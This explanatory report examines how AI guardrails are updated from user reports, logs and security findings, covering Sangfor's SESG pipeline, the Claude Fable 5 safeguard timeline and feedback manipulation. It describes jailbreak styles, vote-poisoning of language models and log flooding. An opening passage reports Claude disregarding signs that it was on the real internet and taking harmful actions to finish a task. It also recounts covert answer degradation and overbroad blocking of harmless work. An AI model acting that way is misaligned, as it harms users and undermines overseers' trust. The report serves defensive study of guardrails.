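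Some questions need an outside investigator, because staff may be reluctant to blame their colleagues or managers. Anthropic agreed to have METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate the earlier break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with the option of an extension. The company's own investigation had found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. An engineer could fix the test's misconfigured connection, but that would not change either tendency, so the review also had to assign someone to address them.

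## How quickly does feedback become a fix, and what does speed cost?

The time between a guardrail's mistake and its correction has four parts: waiting for a first signal, confirming it, writing new examples or rules, and testing and releasing the change. Speeding up one part helps little if another takes most of the time. If a failure goes unnoticed for 72 days, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police did, cutting the repair from five days to one only shortens the total from 77 days to 73.

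User reports of wrongful blocks arrive quickly because the user sees the block at once. Employees in the phishing study began reporting within minutes. Confirming a report is also fairly quick if it includes the request ID. The fix usually takes longest, because many justified complaints concern the policy, and someone has to decide what the new rule should be. When a guardrail misses a harmful answer, the longest wait is for the first signal, since the person who received the answer rarely reports it.

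System logs record a failure as it happens, but nobody learns of it until a person or a program picks out the record. Here too, most of the delay therefore comes before anyone notices the failure, especially for rare misuse.

Red-teamers and outside researchers usually provide a way to reproduce the failure, which makes it quicker to confirm. After that, most of the time goes into building a fix that doesn't block too much, then testing and releasing it. Incident reviews start later because somebody first has to notice the incident. This ranking is based on individual cases, not on a study that timed all three sources.

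### A guardrail that retrains in a day

The most detailed timings come from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), the system that has produced most updates to Sangfor's commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail is a small (1.7-billion-parameter) language model that labels each conversation harmful or harmless and gives a reason. Before SESG, Sangfor's security team found each new threat, annotators labelled fresh data by hand, and engineers retrained the model. The company could update the guardrail to handle three or four new threats a month this way.

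SESG deals with two kinds of failure. In one, a familiar harmful request takes an unfamiliar form, such as a question in classical Chinese about making explosives. In the other, the wording is ordinary but the topic is new to the guardrail, such as advice on how to bet.

The security team collects unfamiliar forms of attack from clients' feedback, its own red-teaming, recent research papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. Customers find most of the new topics. A bank, for example, might notice that its chatbot's guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling. The bank has good reason to report this miss, since it runs the chatbot and did not ask for the betting advice itself.

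SESG also searches live traffic for topics that no customer has reported. It turns each conversation into a vector and compares it with the 10 most similar examples in the guardrail's training data:

novelty score = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. A conversation's score is 1 minus its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours, so an average of 0.92 gives a score of 0.08 and an average of 0.60 gives 0.40. To set the cut-off, the system scores every training example against the rest of the training set and uses the value that 99% of the scores fall below. It recalculates the cut-off after each update, so a topic stops counting as new once the guardrail has been trained on it.

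Even if traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1% of it would exceed this cut-off, or 10,000 of the million requests in the running example. SESG therefore groups the high-scoring conversations by meaning and passes a group to the security team only when it has at least 30 conversations. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

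The 30-request minimum saves the team from reading thousands of odd requests, but it delays the first signal. If the guardrail lets through five requests of a new kind each day and the system groups them all correctly, the group reaches 30 on the sixth day. At one request a week, it takes 30 weeks, so a faster repair would barely shorten the total delay.

### From a confirmed threat to a new version

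Once the team confirms a threat, it writes a description of what separates harmful text from harmless text and attaches at least 30 examples. For gambling, text that coaches someone to bet or cheat is harmful, but text that analyses gambling for a regulator or discourages it is harmless, even if it uses the same vocabulary.

Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new form, a model works out rewriting rules from the team's examples and applies them to plain requests from a collection of more than 100,000. It rewrites both harmful and harmless requests so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat classical Chinese as dangerous in itself. For a new topic, every harmless example closely resembles the harmful ones, such as a question about how to talk someone out of gambling.

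A second stage checks each example's label against the team's description and sends back examples with faulty labels. To decide which examples to keep, it runs the current guardrail on each one eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail is wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard example, plus one easy example for every four hard ones on the side where the guardrail does worse and one for every two on the side where it does better.

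Suppose 1,500 of 2,000 harmful examples are hard for the guardrail, but only 500 of 2,000 harmless ones are. The system keeps all 2,000 hard examples and adds 375 easy harmful and 250 easy harmless ones. Harmful examples then outnumber harmless ones by 2.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, which makes the retrained guardrail less likely to block everything about gambling.

The last stage retrains the guardrail from its base model on all the examples kept so far and tests it. The new version is ready for release if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system returns to generating new examples. If it scores between 90 and 95, the system trains it further with reinforcement learning, which penalises misses more heavily than false alarms. A person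 takes over after a second failure.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Team confirms the threat and prepares the description | 2 |
| Generating examples | 5 |
| Checking and selecting them | 3 |
| Retraining | 6 |
| Total | 16 |
| Total when the extra round of training is needed | 24 |

The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. It went to the security team after two failed attempts, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

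The 16 to 24 hours begin when the team takes up a suspected threat and end with a retrained model. They don't include the wait for a customer's complaint or a thirtieth conversation, or the time Sangfor takes to review a release. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the pace of updates now depends on how fast new threats surface and pass that review. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet repair a failure that develops over a long conversation.

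### How accurate were the fast updates?

Ming and colleagues followed six of the threats through six rounds of updates. The table gives F1 scores on conversations from Sangfor's live traffic that the system had not trained on. The fourth column gives the best score among eight guardrails that other developers had trained once and released, and the last column gives the score for AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself on text that looks unusual.

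| Threat | Before the updates | After six rounds | Best fixed guardrail | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
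| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

The comparison with other guardrails favors SESG because the threats came from Sangfor's own customers and the labels follow Sangfor's own policy. Sangfor's harm categories reflect the content rules of the places where it operates, and one category covers claims about which country a territory belongs to. A guardrail that was never meant to block such claims will score badly on them, however good it is otherwise. AdaptiveGuard did badly on the two misinformation topics for a different reason. The text looked normal, so its detector never flagged it and AdaptiveGuard never retrained.

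Three public collections of jailbreaks, which SESG did not train on, give a fairer test. SESG's scores on them rose from between 71 and 82 before the updates to between 92 and 97 in its final version. On the role-play collection, AdaptiveGuard and one small fixed guardrail scored slightly higher than SESG's final version.

The updates also did little damage to general safety performance. Scores rose slightly on five of six benchmarks and fell from 77.0 to 76.8 on the sixth. One of the five was XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, so the guardrail did not improve on the new threats just by blocking more of everything.

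To find out which steps mattered, the team retrained the guardrail with different selections of examples for two threats. The original guardrail missed most of the harmful gambling requests but blocked most of the harmless role-play.

| Training examples | Gambling: recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Role-play: recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.4 | 97.4% | 66.9% | 84.1 |
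| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.4 |
| SESG's selection, with the two rates for easy examples swapped | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.3 |
| SESG's selection | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from simply having the new examples. SESG's selection beat the full set by about one point on gambling with 32% fewer examples, and matched it on role-play with 44% fewer. Training only on the guardrail's mistakes scored eight or nine points lower. An operator who retrains a classifier only on confirmed errors may therefore make it worse at some of what it already handled well.

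Without the extra round of reinforcement learning, the guardrail would have stayed below the release bar of 95 on two of the six threats. The extra round for role-play framing raised that score from 93.5 to 98.4, and the scores on all four earlier threats rose too. But the score on requests disguised as mathematics, which the guardrail had not yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This is a single case, but it suggests that more training on known threats can make a guardrail slightly worse at the next one.

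The release rule also has gaps. It compares each version only with the one before, so two successive drops of 4 points on an older threat would both pass. It also sets no limit on wrongful blocks in ordinary traffic. If 1.5% of all the harmless requests in the running example were blocked, that would be about 15,000 wrongful blocks, compared with 9,990 now. The real number would probably be much lower, since most harmless requests look nothing like the ones in a gambling test, but someone has to measure it before release.

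### Learning from a single example

SESG needs 30 examples of a threat. An earlier paper, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), tested whether one would be enough. The team showed a guardrail one successful example of each of six known jailbreak methods, such as writing a request in a cipher or leading the model towards it over several turns. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, each with the same style but a different harmful aim, and the team used these to update the guardrail in five ways.

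Retraining the guardrail's classifier worked best. It cut the success rate of the observed attack methods by a factor of more than 240, and of new variations by more than 15. An attack that had worked half the time would work about once in 500 attempts, or about 3 times in 100 if the attacker varied it. Text-matching patterns written by a language model were also effective against the original attacks, but did much worse against variations. In one pair of tests, for instance, the observed attack used a Caesar cipher and the variation used Morse code. These results support Cisco's practice of deploying a narrow pattern first for immediate cover and a retrained classifier later.

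The number of imitations mattered a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains overall. Generating more imitations mainly takes computing time, so this part of the delay is the easiest to shorten by spending money.

All five methods made the guardrail refuse slightly more harmless requests from WildChat, and retraining had the smallest effect. That result is probably too favourable. Peng and colleagues note that the original classifier had most likely not been trained on WildChat, while the retraining included requests from it, so some of the benefit may come from familiarity with the test material. The requests had also been filtered for inappropriate content, which would remove many of the borderline cases that guardrails get wrong. SESG's paired examples protect better against such refusals because they include harmless requests in the suspicious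 form.

The experiment also assumed that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. The researchers supplied the first example themselves, so the experiment left out the time it takes to find one. In practice, someone has to find an example before it can be used, and a skilled attacker will try to keep it hidden.

### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Sangfor's team could agree fairly quickly on what each update should block. Anthropic, its users and the US government disagreed about what Claude Fable 5's guardrails should block, and changes that required a new rule took the longest.

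| Date in 2026 | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with deliberately broad filters | Its own assessment of the risks |
| June 10 | Hidden limits on AI development work become visible | Public complaints |
| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws the model | A finding by Amazon researchers, then a government order |
| July 1 | The model returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | The same finding |
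| August 7 | New rules allow most everyday biology questions | False positives that Anthropic had expected since launch |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities | Unclear; Anthropic had promised fewer false positives |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 | Unclear |

At launch, Anthropic tuned the filters cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and when they did, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Security testing had shaped the decision. An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives.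 It therefore planned to use logs in the later corrections, but it has not attributed any of the changes above to them.

When one Anthropic safeguard detected work on developing frontier language models, it weakened the answer without notifying the user, for example by altering the prompt. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Users could not have reported the safeguard from experience because they could not see it. They learned of it from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash within hours of the release. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

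By late on June 10, Anthropic had agreed to send such requests openly to Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. This was the fastest correction of the series, probably because Anthropic could reuse an existing fallback and didn't need a new definition of harm. The change made the restriction visible but didn't remove it. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

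Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials and then spoke to the Treasury secretary. Its sources say the call had been arranged earlier for an unrelated matter. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

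The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take the model down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model.

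Anthropic and officials also disagreed about whether the finding was serious. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that other available models could do the same, while officials said it gave access to dangerous capabilities. Reproducing the finding was not enough to confirm it, because the two sides had no shared measure of severity. Anthropic proposed its severity criteria at the end of the same month.

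According to Anthropic, the withdrawal took nine hours from the first call. It stopped the jailbreak by blocking all use of the model. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so everyone lost access for more than 18 days.

During those 18 days, Anthropic trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and US government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. It is unclear how much of the time went to training, testing and negotiation. Training may have taken only a small part of it, since retraining Sangfor's much smaller guardrail took about six hours.

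The new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging, and some users blamed the model. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that people who used the returning model in July were convinced it had become less intelligent. Within a day, an outside benchmarking firm showed that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies users of each fallback, but users still complained about quality, and an engineer looking for guardrail errors could easily overlook those complaints.

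Anthropic knew before launch that its biology filter would block many harmless questions, so it did not have to wait for feedback. The improvement still took 59 days from launch, or about 40 excluding the suspension. Anthropic spent several weeks of that time on new rules and retraining. Biology fallbacks then fell by about 85%, mostly because fewer everyday questions about health and education triggered them. Professional researchers benefited much less because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

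Smaller adjustments may have come sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on June 10 but got a normal answer soon afterwards. With only one question asked twice, it's unclear whether Anthropic had changed the filter or the result varied by chance.

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that two outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's safeguards before its release, that the company Gray Swan ran further automated tests, and that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the September improvements. This matches the August figure and may well describe the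 same change, so counting both could overstate the progress.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in early testing, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. If the August and November figures were measured the same way, about 9 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch would remain.

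### Why fewer blocks may not mean fewer errors

In the running example, a 55% cut would reduce blocks from 10,940 to 4,923. Very different changes to the guardrail could produce that drop.

| | Blocks | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,940 | 9,990 | 50 |
| The classifier tells requests apart better | 4,923 | 3,973 | 50 |
| The classifier blocks 55% fewer requests of every kind | 4,923 | 4,496 | 573 |

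Users would notice little difference between the last two rows, but in the last one the guardrail misses more than eleven times as many harmful requests as before. The total number of errors doesn't show this increase either. It falls by about half in that row because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

A change in policy can also lower the number of recorded errors, as it did when Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities. But the risk has risen if some of the newly permitted requests help attackers.

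Changes in traffic can also change the figures. If security professionals who sent 6,017 of the wrongly blocked requests gained access to Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, and used it instead, Fable's figures would match the second row of the table with no change to the classifier. Anthropic expanded its verification programme for security professionals in October, a month before it released Fable 5.2, so a comparison of live traffic before and after the release could include some of this effect. Running the old and new versions of Fable on the same requests would avoid it.

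Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. If so, the drop in blocks is a real improvement for users. But Anthropic's claim needs support from tests of what the guardrail misses, because the 55% figure doesn't measure misses.

### When a quick, broad fix is worth its cost

The best argument for Fable 5's broad filters is that they allowed an earlier release. A precise filter did not exist in June, and Anthropic estimates that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As thezvi points out, the alternative to a fallback in 5% of cases was the older model for every request, not a fallback in 1% of cases.

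That argument is convincing for someone who mostly writes ordinary software. It is much weaker for biologists, who gained little from the early release because nearly all their questions went to the older model, even though the average rate was 5%. The argument also covers only the launch, not the stricter classifier of July 1, which made an existing product worse for people doing harmless coding to block something that weaker models could already do.

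Safeguards can also hinder people whose work is unrelated to the danger. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

However, an operator often has to act before it knows whether attackers are using a technique. Financial Express cites a report that US officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the Amazon jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputed it. If the suspicion had been right and the capability had been unique to Fable, even a few days' delay could have been harmful. But Anthropic's tests indicated that the capability was available elsewhere. If so, taking the model offline would have done little to hinder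 a determined attacker.

The severity of a finding should therefore determine how much collateral blocking is acceptable in the first hours, and less severe findings can wait for a narrower fix. Anthropic, for example, plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

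A broad fix also becomes harder to justify once a narrow one exists. Suppose the guardrail in the running example handles a million requests a day, and a new technique accounts for 40 of its 50 daily misses. An emergency rule stops all 40 but blocks 5,000 more harmless requests, or 125 for each harmful one. Two days later, engineers have a retrained classifier that stops 38 of the 40 and adds only 200 wrongful blocks. Keeping the emergency rule would then catch two more harmful requests a day but wrongly block 4,800 more harmless ones, or 2,400 for each extra catch. That is too many for most kinds of harmful request, so the emergency rule should expire on the day the classifier goes live.

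## Can feedback be manipulated?

A guardrail that learns quickly from feedback also learns quickly from false feedback. An attacker who can influence the next update may not need a jailbreak, because the operator will have loosened the filter for them. The documented cases of such manipulation come from email and social platforms, and the closest experiments trained language models rather than filters, so the findings may not apply directly to guardrails.

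### How each source can go wrong

User reports are the easiest to corrupt, since anyone with an account can file one. People who want a filter loosened can complain about correct blocks, and people who want a topic suppressed can report harmless answers as dangerous. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) separates reports meant to harm a person from "poison reports", which trick a platform into accepting falsehoods, making true reports harder to recognise. Even false reports that staff would reject take up their time. If staff can check 250 randomly chosen reports a week, and 2,000 false ones arrive alongside 200 true ones, they will reach about 23 of the true ones.

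Attackers usually can't edit a guardrail's logs, but they can fill them with requests. In the earlier sampling example, reviewers read half of the 9,060 requests that scored just below the threshold and found 15 of the 30 misses among them. If attackers add 27,180 harmless requests in the same range, reviewers who read the same number as before cover only one request in eight and find about 4 misses. The extra requests increase total traffic by less than 3%. Capping how many requests from one account can enter the review sample would reduce the effect. Extra requests like these are a greater danger to a guardrail that retrains itself on unusual traffic without human review, because whoever sends the traffic chooses its training examples.

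Security findings are harder to fake because an engineer can try to reproduce them, but their importance is easy to inflate. A researcher whose payment depends on severity has a reason to understate how many attempts failed, or to submit variations of one technique as separate discoveries. A company that sells guardrails benefits from showing that a rival's product fails, and the team that built a guardrail may prefer that its testers find few problems. Reviewers can't lower a level on Anthropic's draft severity scale, so an inflated score on one criterion could also inflate the final rating.

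Operators can reduce the risk of overstated findings by having someone other than the finder score each one and by asking how many attempts the finder made. These checks take time and may annoy honest researchers, who could publish their findings instead of reporting them. Without the checks, however, an overstated finding may lead to an emergency rule that blocks thousands of harmless requests.

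### Manipulation and sincere disagreement

Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. Coordination alone doesn't meet this definition. If an association of toxicologists asks its members to report every time a guardrail blocks routine work, the reports will arrive together and sound alike, and they may all be true. A sudden rise in complaints is also weak evidence of manipulation, because a faulty update can cause one overnight.

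A better test of manipulation is whether the reports misstate facts, such as what the request was, who sent it or what it was for. Toxicologists who describe their work accurately and argue that the guardrail should allow it are disagreeing with the policy. An operator who dismisses their reports as an attack loses evidence about who is affected by the safety margin.

Some reporting campaigns are hard to classify because the participants believe in them. In *Let's report our rivals*, Zhao and Chen (2023) studied Chinese fans who report posts they think reflect badly on their favourite celebrities. They collected public posts from 230 accounts that coordinate such campaigns on the social network Weibo and interviewed seven participants. The coordinators published lists of posts to report, told fans which reasons to give, and had them check in afterwards. Zhao and Chen estimate that, in their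 most active months, the campaigns may have produced more than 70 million reports and led to the suspension of millions of posts.

The suspension figure is rough because Zhao and Chen took a daily sample of 100 reported links and checked only whether each was still accessible, so the figure includes posts that had disappeared for other reasons. Campaigns with more participants were more likely to end in a suspension, although a post that broke the rules might attract more participants.

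### Cases from email and social platforms

Other campaigns were plainly deceptive. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that tried to have activists and other government critics removed from Facebook. The network filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against its targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. A defence that detected only fake accounts would therefore have missed much of this activity.

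Attempts to tighten a filter in this way probably threaten a private chatbot less than they threaten a social network, because outsiders can't report conversations they can't see. Outsiders could still report answers that people share publicly, or claim that a whole topic is dangerous.

Attempts to loosen a filter are more relevant to guardrails, and the best evidence of them comes from email. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein does not say how much any of these attempts changed the filter.

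*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to control other people's accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The paper's detection method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. If that rate is a share of honest accounts, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them. Ignoring a suspected account's votes is therefore safer than closing the account.

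On some platforms, most reports are honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found a high correlation between the number of abuse reports each Yahoo Answers user filed and the number that human inspectors upheld, and concluded that users were generally not exploiting the system. The correlation would also be high if inspectors had rejected the same share of every user's reports, so it is better evidence that few users habitually abused the reporting system than that nearly all reports were right. Still, an operator who treats every report as a possible attack would probably waste many good ones.

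### Poisoned votes in language-model training

*FDI* (2024) was an early study of attacks on code-writing models through user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) later tested what an attacker could achieve with only prompts and up or down votes. The simulated attacker got a model to give a false answer some of the time and upvoted it whenever it appeared. The team then trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix of these votes and ordinary feedback.

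In one test, 200 of 2,000 training examples were poisoned to promote a false claim about an imaginary animal. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement, it chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of overall quality would not have revealed the attack.

Honest votes did little to weaken the effect of poisoned ones. In a test with false financial news, the unmodified model chose the false statement 34% of the time, compared with 73% after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other things and doesn't counteract them.

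The attack was much weaker when the model generated its own answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned, no false facts appeared in its answers. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false facts appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of answers with only 200 poisoned examples, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely.

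A guardrail that labels text "safe" or "unsafe" makes a forced choice, the setting where the attack worked best. A guardrail trained directly on users' votes might therefore be vulnerable, although the team did not test one. Also, nobody in the experiment checked the votes against a policy. LiSA, the rule-learning system described earlier, held up fairly well against wrong labels, but those errors were random rather than part of an attack.

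### Weighting reporters by their record

Spam filters have a well-developed defence against manipulated feedback. *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*, by Prakash and O'Donnell, describes the system behind their company Cloudmark's products. When a user reports a message as spam, the software reduces it to a short fingerprint that stays the same if a spammer makes small changes to the message. The system blocks messages with that fingerprint only after several trusted users have reported it.

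Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* explains how users earn that trust. The company began with a few hand-picked reporters. Everyone else starts with no trust, gains a little by being among the first to report something that trusted users confirm, and loses more by contradicting them. If trusted users say a blocked message is legitimate, the system can remove the block within seconds.

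Suppose a chatbot's guardrail blocks questions about vaccine side effects. Two hundred established users report these blocks as mistakes, while a coordinated campaign submits 600 reports from new accounts calling the topic dangerous. In a simple count, the campaign outnumbers the established users three to one. If the operator gives each established user's report a weight of 0.8 and each new account's report a weight of 0.05, the totals become 160 and 30, so the established users outweigh the campaign. The table shows how this result depends on which accounts are new.

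| Situation | Honest total | Coordinated total |
|---|---|---|
| Every report counts equally | 200 | 600 |
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.05 | 160 | 30 |
| Half of the honest users are new | 85 | 30 |
| All of the honest users are new | 10 | 30 |
| 174 of the coordinated accounts have earned a weight of 0.8 | 160 | 160.5 |

Reports from new honest users count for as little as the attackers' reports, which matters most when a product has just launched or reached a new country. Attackers can also make up for low weights by using more accounts, since 3,200 new accounts would match the 160 points of the established users. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that the company removed about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, which it believes someone was probably storing so that they would look old and legitimate later. An account's age is therefore a poor basis for trust. A starting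 weight of zero, as at Cloudmark, prevents attackers from gaining influence by adding new accounts, but it also gives no weight to reports from honest newcomers.

Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, published a full set of rules for a similar system. A user's trust t lies between 0 and 1 and changes as follows:

after a rewarded report: new t = t + α(1 − t)

after a false "not spam" report: new t = t − βt

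With a low α and a high β, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. If α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and the trust threshold is 0.9, a new user needs 22 rewards to reach the threshold. One false report then cuts the user's trust to 0.09, and the user needs 21 more rewards to reach the threshold again. Users can earn only one reward per period, so if a period is a day, an attacker must behave well for at least 22 days to become trusted.

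The team simulated 1,000 users, of whom 15% were malicious and filed false reports 70% of the time. These strict settings kept all malicious users out of the trusted group, but also excluded 22% of the honest ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, every honest user qualified, but 14% of the trusted group was malicious, almost the same share as in the whole population. Even under the strict settings, more attackers qualified when they reported correctly more often. Cloudmark argues that such attackers have to do useful work first and lose trust as soon as they cheat. That protection is weaker on obscure topics, where few trusted users can contradict them.

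Reputation would be harder to use for guardrails. Thousands of people receive the same spam message and can confirm one another's reports, but most prompts are unique, so an operator would have to judge reporters against staff decisions. Most reporters would also send too few reports to build up a record. In the phishing study, most sent six or fewer, so hardly anyone would earn 22 rewards.

Another obstacle is that guardrail operators mostly need reports of wrongful blocks, and Zheleva and colleagues' system doesn't use reputation to reverse blocks. Trusted users can get a message blocked, but "not spam" reports can't get one released. They only lower the trust of users who file them falsely. The email provider could work this way because its users sent about 1.5 million spam reports a day and only 30,000 "not spam" reports.

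A reputation system can also treat an unpopular opinion as an error. Cloudmark found that some newsletters kept switching between "spam" and "not spam" because trusted users disagreed about them. It began to mark such messages as contested and use each recipient's settings to decide how to classify them. A guardrail operator could similarly send contested topics to the people who write the policy, without penalising users on either side.

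### Other defences and their costs

Limits per account stop a few people from dominating the data. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples each user can contribute or giving later ones less weight. If each report counts half as much as the one before, a single account can never count for more than two full reports. This would not reduce the influence of 600 accounts that file one report each, and it would discount the reports of a professional tester who finds 50 real errors. Such limits also encourage attackers to buy accounts, and Bursztein says their widespread use is a major reason for the busy black market in accounts.

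Having a person confirm reports before training is a stronger defence, because the decision then depends on the requests and not on the number of complaints. If the 800 reports in the example concern only 40 different requests, then at five minutes each, staff can review the requests in a little over three hours, compared with 67 hours to read every report separately. But reviewers can't confirm everything, such as whether a tester has a client's permission. Cloudmark adds that expert review doesn't scale well and works badly for languages the experts can't read.

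An operator can also set different requirements for loosening and tightening the filter. Wrongly allowing a request can harm people outside the conversation, so the operator should confirm that a permissive change is justified before making it. A restrictive change can sometimes take effect sooner, with an expiry date. But if the operator tightens the filter whenever enough people complain, campaigns like those in Vietnam and on Weibo can easily use complaints to silence others. Bursztein advises against ever letting feedback trigger penalties directly. Someone should therefore read a few of the reported answers before even an urgent restriction takes effect.

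Some manipulation will get through, so operators need a way to undo it. If an operator discovers in March that 600 reports from January were coordinated, it can remove them and retrain, provided it has kept the original reports and a record of which accounts sent them and which updates they influenced. This is simplest for a system such as Sangfor's, which retrains its guardrail from the base model each time. If the reports are gone and each update was built on the last, the operator may have to return to the version from before the campaign and lose every good correction made since. However, stored reports may contain private conversations that users expected the company to delete. If the operator deletes reports after a set period, it has to discover a campaign within that period to remove its effects cleanly.

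## How can the three sources be combined?

User reports, system logs and security findings expose different errors, and each has its own weaknesses. The table's entries on reliability and corruption draw partly on studies of phishing, spam and social media, because few researchers have compared the three sources for guardrails.

| | User reports | System logs | Security-team findings |
|---|---|---|---|
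| Errors seen | Mostly wrongful blocks | Both kinds, mixed in with correct decisions | Mostly misses, plus causes outside the filter |
| Reliability of one item | Fair: 81% of reports about blocks are justified in the running example | Good evidence of what the guardrail did, poor evidence that it was wrong | High once an engineer has reproduced it, low for unchecked automated results |
| Usual delay | Minutes to days for a block, often no report at all for a miss | None to record an error, sometimes months to notice it | Can come before release for red-teaming, weeks or months after the event for incident reviews |
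| Main bias | Towards frequent and expert users, and people with a motive to complain | Towards cases the guardrail flagged, because reviewers usually read those | Towards new and severe attacks |
| Ease of corruption | Easy for anyone with an account | Hard to alter, easy to flood | Hard to fake, easy to exaggerate |

### Why a single score misleads

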